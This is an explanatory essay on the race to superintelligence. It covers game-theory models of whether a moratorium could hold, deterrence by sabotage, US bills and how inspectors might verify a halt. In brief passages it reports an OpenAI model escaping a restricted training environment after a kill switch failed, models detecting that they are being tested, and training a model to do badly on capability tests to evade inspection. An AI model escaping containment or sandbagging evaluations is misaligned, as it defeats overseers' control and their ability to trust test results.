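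The company said it paused because of the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities. It had other reasons, since the attack had damaged its reputation and exposed it to legal trouble. The pause supports the idea that accidents and liability can make a developer more careful even in a close race, an effect the original model leaves out.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described stronger protections against harmful hacking. The company may have solved its problems quickly, or it may have been in a hurry to sell the model; the dates alone don't show which. On 20 September a different, internal model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. The kill switch failed, and OpenAI paused training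 again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI had learned a good deal from the first accident, but not enough to prevent another within about two months.

An earlier delay shows how hard it is to tell whether safety or sales mattered more to a developer. In 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, and its vice president of research said the company's "bar for an open source model is high". A high bar is sensible because nobody can recall published weights. ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again* noted that the extra time could also help OpenAI position the model against competing ones.

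ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI's pause partly answers Anthropic's argument against stopping alone, because a leading company stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and still released what it called its most capable model soon afterwards. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, because rivals could use that time to overtake OpenAI.

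## Whether the race could be stopped before anyone wins

Rivals can overtake a developer that pauses alone, but if all developers paused together, none would lose its place. Many people think an agreement to pause is impossible because each side would gain by breaking it. Others think a rational government would keep to it as long as it believed its rival was doing the same. Much of this dispute is about how bad governments think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race.

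### When each side gains by breaking the agreement

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when the race to AGI has this structure. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of a catastrophe.

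A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The table shows what each country gets if c is 1, with Country 1's payoff first.

| | Country 2 keeps to the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to the baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
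| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, though they would each have gotten 6 if neither had accelerated.

If c is 3 instead, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5, so it has no reason to break an agreement that gives it 6. But a country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates gets 1, and it would get 3 by accelerating too. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and the countries have to settle on caution, which is better for both. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

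Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Until it does, the countries earn money from ordinary AI, and if one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. In the example with c at 1, suppose each country earns 1 per round while both are cautious, 0.5 once both accelerate, and 1.5 while it accelerates alone. Mutual caution then holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50%. When AGI is close, little time is left to punish a rival, so an agreement would be easier to keep if countries made it early. They also have to be able to detect cheating in order to punish it.

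### When each side would rather stop

Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for superintelligence. If racing could lead to war, an uncontrolled AI or a coup at home, a government should prefer that nobody builds one, even if it could build one unopposed. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

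| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A doesn't need to be certain that State B will hold back. If p is the probability that B does, A's expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

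How imperfect it could be depends on the payoffs, which are invented. In the RAND example with c at 3, the same calculation shows that a country should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure its rival will do the same. A good deal of suspicion would therefore break an agreement under one set of payoffs but not under the other.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simpler test. If a country builds superintelligence while its rival holds back, it gains G if its system is aligned and loses L if the system causes a disaster. Holding back is better if the probability of disaster is above

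G/(G + L).

This threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because in this model nobody wins if both sides stop. One commenter objected that leaders might value winning more than the post assumes, since a safe superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

### A model of a moratorium

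A real halt might only postpone the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine this case. Two states each choose to race or to pause, where pausing means taking every precaution before going further. Even if both pause, one of them eventually wins, but it wins safely. The model has five variables:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the leading state is ahead.
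- W, the winner's advantage, works like e in the 2013 race model, with a safe win again worth 1.
- C is the cost of a catastrophe, on the same scale. Both states pay it, whoever caused it.
- σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.
- s is the probability that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

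Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state gains an advantage equivalent to 0.15 of extra capability. When the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

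#### The two thresholds for equal rivals

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state whose rival pauses gets 0.5 by pausing too and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) by racing. The two payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6. When C is higher, each state prefers to pause if its rival does.

A state that pauses while its rival races cuts its own chance of winning to 18%. It lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win. A state will therefore pause alone only if C is above about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't.

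For the general case, let r be the probability that the rival wins when both choose the same policy, and let b = (1 − s)/σ. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ Wr(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1,

and pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sWr(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Halving the winner's advantage to 0.5 lowers the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.3 and 3.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore help a moratorium as much as greater fear of a catastrophe would. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers the thresholds, to about 0.8 and 2.2 with W at 1 and σ at 0.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to bring victory.

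#### Four possible outcomes

Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" that the model can produce:

- Preemption: both states race.
- Trust: both states pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races.
- Safe Harmony: both states pause without needing to trust each other.

The table shows the values of C that lead to each outcome for three capability gaps, calculated from their formulas with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

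| Capability gap (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A leader that is 0.2 ahead would lose 0.15 by pausing and still be the favourite, so it stops fairly readily. The follower has less to lose by gambling, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will stop. Equal rivals must fear catastrophe even more before both will pause without trusting each other.

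#### What the model leaves out

Under the model, a moratorium seems better than racing if governments believe that racing carries a 15% risk of extinction, because extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If a government thought the risk was only 1% and the gain in speed was the same, extinction would have to be about 38 times as bad as winning is good to justify a moratorium. People who disagree about a moratorium often disagree about this probability, which game theory can't settle.

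Roussel and colleagues concede that they treat the cost of a catastrophe as a fact both states know, when in reality each would have its own opinion. They list other simplifications:

- There are only two states, and they choose once.
- They can't take a middle course, such as continuing with more care.
- Each knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is.
- Each acts as one rational person, with no elections or rival parties.
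- The race ends with the first superintelligence, though a loser might go on to build its own.

They expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder, and that uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier.

They also argue that fear of a catastrophe is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. Most of this evidence concerns researchers, the public, or governments that have since changed. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Two of the paper's seven authors, one of them Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. This is a reason to check the paper's reading of political trends, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

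### The case for racing anyway

Advocates of racing can accept all of this and still doubt that a rival would stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". If he is right, the choice is between racing and pausing alone, and in the model above pausing alone barely reduces the risk.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational despite the danger. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. It therefore chooses to build. An agreement would change this choice only if it lowered the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10%.

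A secret violation of a halt would be especially dangerous because the state that kept its word couldn't recover the time it lost. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a negotiated halt would also lock in the present balance of power, and that the United States may not want to give up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic.

These are good arguments against stopping alone and relying on luck, but they are weaker against an agreement that both sides can check. Fear that a rival will cheat is a reason to insist on inspections, and it justifies racing only after inspections have failed or the rival has refused them.

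### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also stop one another without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. States that expected this would have little reason to try.

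Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. They argue that states already have the means:

- Leading data centres are too large, and give off too much heat, to hide easily underground.
- Security at most AI companies is lax.
- A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The clearest trigger for sabotage would be a large number of AIs doing AI research with full autonomy. States would start with mild interference and warn that more severe measures would follow.

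Wildeford and Delaney, two of those critics, argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. AI improves in many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A victim could rebuild its data centres or spread the work over many sites. The threat of an attack might not be believable either, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that it would be harder for states to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes.

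That last objection looks serious after 2026. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal data, to estimate how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service might steal the same data, but would also have to interpret it correctly and quickly.

In *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis emphasises that deterrence schemes assume people can recognise a dangerous level of progress and stop it before it leads to superintelligence. There might be very little time to do so, because he argues that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. They point out that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody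 has used one to take down its power grid.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, which is the same thing it would lose if it ignored the threat and was sabotaged. Even a 90% chance of sabotage would leave a 10% chance of winning, so a determined state might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow such a state, force it to spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions. Sabotage would therefore buy time, but it would stop a determined state from racing only if the attacks kept succeeding or the state feared something worse.

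Rehman's two co-authors, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, have each proposed a way to lower the tension. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. This strategy could make a surprise attack less tempting, but it isn't meant to win the race or slow it, and it would give safety researchers no extra time.

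Sabotage might be most useful for enforcing an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could reliably detect and stop violations. Yudkowsky has gone further, writing in TIME that countries must be willing "to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a threat is easier to justify when it enforces a rule the other side has accepted, though it could still start a war.

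### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would be dangerous even for a country that cares only about its own security, because the country could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI.

The risk of losing is a reason not to start a race, but a weak one if the rival is already racing. Rendall and colleagues therefore examine whether China is. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States doesn't consistently act as if it were in a decisive race either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

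Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, not the government's, but public statements wouldn't reveal a secret state project. The evidence as a whole supports testing whether China would agree to a halt, but it doesn't show that the United States could safely stop without such an agreement.

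War could come about in several ways. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals might both expect to win. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its weapons. A state that feared falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Taiwan, where the two countries might fight anyway, also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

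Rendall and colleagues are less sure that either side would attack to stop the other's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They might think differently if they saw an intelligence explosion under way. The United States, for example, risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

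Unlike the other two risks, losing control would harm both sides, so it gives rivals a reason to cooperate even if they can't agree to stop. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a method that makes an AI follow its operators' intentions could also make it a better weapon, while a permissive action link doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

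### Where policy stood in December 2026

The best-known call for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute's polling found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

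The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a reasonable objection to the United States stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that includes China.

In September 2026, heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. President Trump played down the calls, according to an NPR report that Rendall and colleagues cite, and he has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration and other critics of regulation point to the risk of losing ground to competitors. The companies' position is awkward because they were asking governments to slow a race they were still running, but they could consistently do both if they believed that stopping alone is useless and stopping together is worthwhile.

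Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | How far it could slow the race |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | It could block particular models |
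| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | It could delay releases, but a company might already be using the model internally |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models | It could limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start |

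The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the US government the power to halt development. No American law could bind Chinese developers, but if the government already had evaluators inside American AI companies, it could more easily prove to China that those companies had stopped.

China's public statements do not rule out talks. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but warns that such remarks are hard for outsiders to interpret. A leader who worries about losing control may still refuse to let in foreign inspectors. Rendall and colleagues suggest first bringing more Chinese experts into existing international discussions of AI safety.

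### What a halt would have to measure

Arms control inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. Political scientists have proposed this trade-off as a main reason why arms control is rare, and Katzke and Futerman use it to judge the prospects for AI. Agreements work best when inspectors can tell the banned technology from permitted uses and when it isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. States could protect their secrets by keeping those sites separate from the computers their armed forces use.

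Newer evidence makes this harder to rely on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

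If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips can carry out 10²⁶ operations in about three months. They would draw roughly a twentieth of the power of Colossus 2, so inspectors who watched only the largest sites could miss them. A limit on computing power would also have to fall over time. If algorithms became five times as efficient each year, after two years 1,200 chips could do the same job. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

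A halt would therefore need to cover several things at once.

| What the halt limits | What inspectors could examine | How a developer might evade them |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip sales, the location of chips and the electricity they use | Spreading the work over many small sites |
| More capable models | Records of training, and tests of unreleased models | Using more efficient algorithms, or training a model to do badly on the tests |
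| AI that does AI research | Companies' internal computing use, and interviews with staff | Presenting the research as ordinary product development |
| Secret projects | Reports from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Hiding the work inside a military programme |

Some of these measures exist only as proposals. Hendrycks and Khoja say that work on chips that report their location and on AI-assisted data centre inspections is early but promising. Capability tests are also less reliable than counting chips, because current models often detect that they are being tested.

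Inspections don't have to catch every violation. If a government is only 50% confident that its rival has stopped, and its inspectors would detect a violation 70% of the time, one clean inspection raises its confidence to 77%. That is enough for it to hold back in the stricter of the two trust dilemmas above, which requires two-thirds confidence. With a 20% detection rate, a clean inspection would raise confidence only to about 56%, and both sides would go back to racing. Katzke and Futerman think political will is the greater obstacle, since governments will accept intrusive inspections only if they already believe the race is more dangerous than letting inspectors in.
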